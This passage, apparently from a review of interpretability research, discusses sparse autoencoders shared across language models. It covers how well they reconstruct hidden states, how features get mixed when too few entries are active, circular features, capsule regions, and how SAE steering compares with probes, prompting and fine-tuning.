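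### Do these results conflict?

Huang and colleagues use steering to show that a translated direction can be sufficient to push a model towards a concept. Usama and Chang use removal to test whether some shared information is necessary for the model's usual answers. A direction could be sufficient without being necessary, for example if a model responds to a strong harmfulness signal but its refusals normally depend on something else.

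They also studied different things, since harmfulness and happiness are properties of a text and correctness is a property of the model's performance. Two models could represent the same concepts in their middle layers but combine them differently in later layers. Steering would then move both models towards the same topic even if they solved a problem by different methods.

The results would conflict if a concept's direction transferred from another model steered a model well, but removing that direction changed nothing even though the model normally depends on the concept. Neither paper tests this. A direct test would remove one shared entry from several models on the same texts and compare how their predictions change at each token. Averages could hide a difference, because two models might rely on the entry equally often but on different texts.

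### The part of the state that no entry explains

Such a test would cover only what the dictionary contains, and SharedSAE leaves about 20% of the variation in hidden states unexplained. The effect on predictions is probably larger than the dictionary's score of 0.957 for prediction recovered suggests. The formula for this score is

$$\text{prediction recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

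Here *L* is the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions with the average state, the rebuilt state or its normal state. The average state is such a poor substitute that even a flawed rebuilt state can score close to 1. Qwen3 scored 0.958, and its normal cross-entropy in this test was 2.38. If the average state raised the cross-entropy by 7 (a figure invented for illustration), a score of 0.958 would mean that the rebuilt state raised it by about 0.29. The model would then typically give the correct token about a quarter less probability than it normally does.

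The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which avoids this generous comparison, averages 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for dedicated SAEs. Sharing therefore increases the disturbance by about a fifth, and most of it would occur even without sharing.

When Ognev and colleagues masked the entries used by only one model, the fraction of that model's variance explained changed by about 0.001, so SharedSAE's entries capture very little that is specific to one model. Any larger differences would have to be in the variance that the entries leave unexplained. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder left much of the difference between base and chat models unexplained. Comparing only entries could therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

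### Features that need more than one direction

A dictionary can also rebuild a feature well but describe it badly. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, with day *k* (from 0 to 6) at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Days 1 and 6 both have the value 0.62 on the first coordinate, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. An SAE could learn seven entries, one for each day, but the list wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. Steering from one day to the next would also require rotating the state around the circle, and strengthening a single entry pushes the state off the circle instead.

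*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) cites Engels and colleagues (2024) for the idea that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional. It describes a concept as a region called a capsule. The method takes the hidden states of 50 examples and finds their average direction, the largest angle between any of them and that direction, and their minimum and maximum lengths. The capsule contains every hidden state within those angle and length limits.

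On average, 94.3% of new examples of a concept fell inside its capsule. This is very weak evidence about the concept's shape, because we would expect about 94% to fall inside for almost any cloud of points. A capsule has three limits, each set by the most extreme of 50 earlier examples, and a new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding each limit.

The researchers also measured how specific the regions are. A score of 0.5 means that texts without the concept fall inside its region as often as texts with it. Capsules for groups of related words in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.79, but those for human-labelled meanings scored only 0.57. At that level, roughly 70% of texts without the concept also fall inside. A capsule has only one central direction, so it couldn't reveal a circle either. Describing concepts as regions is reasonable, but these results don't show how many concepts need it.

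### Too few active entries

An entry can also mix two concepts because the SAE is limited to too few active entries at a time. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and always have strength 1 when present. The first concept is present in 80% of the texts that contain the second, so the state is (1, 1) in those texts and (0, 1) in the other 20%. If only one entry can be active, an entry for the second concept alone, (0, 1), has an average squared error of 0.8 across all these texts. A mixed entry that points along (1, 1) has an error of 0 on the first group and 0.5 on the second, which averages 0.1, so training favours the mixed entry.

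Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show this on artificial data with known features. The data had five features, two of them active on average, and an SAE that also used two entries on average recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 entries on average, and training moved it away from that solution towards entries that mixed features. When features tended to exclude each other, the mixtures included some features with a negative sign. In a language model, an entry for French poetry might include a negative "Harry Potter" component, because the two rarely occur together.

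In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the SAE could use only five entries at a time. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active entries also made some entries mix features, but many stayed correct, whereas allowing too few affected every entry. Starting with too many active entries and reducing the number during training worked well, but starting with too few caused lasting damage.

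The number of active features in a real model is unknown, so the researchers propose checking it indirectly by measuring the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct number, because mixed entries have parts in common. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that use only a few SAE entries performed best at the number this check suggests. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active entries.

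SharedSAE uses 128 entries for every model, although the models may differ in how many features they normally have active. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen number could mix features within an entry. Agreement between the models wouldn't rule this out, because all four process the same texts, in which the same concepts tend to occur together, so training could produce the same mixture in each. Steering with such an entry would push every model towards both concepts, and the label might mention only one.

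### When a simpler method does better

If the concept is already known, researchers may not need a dictionary. They can train a classifier on labelled examples or use the difference between average hidden states as a steering vector. For classification, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with such simple probes on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. For steering, Arad and colleagues report these scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods where higher scores are better.

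| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, in AxBench's own test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, in Arad and colleagues' test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only entries with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues say that choosing entries by output score improves SAE steering two to three times. However, their own baseline without selection already scored well above AxBench's, and selection improved on that baseline by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Selection also discards entries, so a user might find none left for the concept they want. Prompting remains far better than SAE steering, even with selection.

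*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this loss by measuring steering scores at different shares of retained entries. On Gemma 2 2B, selecting entries by both what activates them and what they do beat no selection by 23.2% and the output score by 30.5%. If both figures use the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no selection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports more favourable results for selection. In three models, choosing the entries that most changed the model's confidence in its next token gave better steering than the output score or no selection. Choosing entries by their effects probably helps, but how much depends on the model and the test.

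Defenders of SAEs reply that an SAE's main purpose is to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to suspect the concept first. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, hadn't known that the models differed in refusing on copyright grounds until they found an entry for it. Once researchers have found such an entry, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe, which may detect the concept more reliably. With a shared dictionary, they also have a candidate entry for the concept in every other model, but they still have to check its effect in each one.
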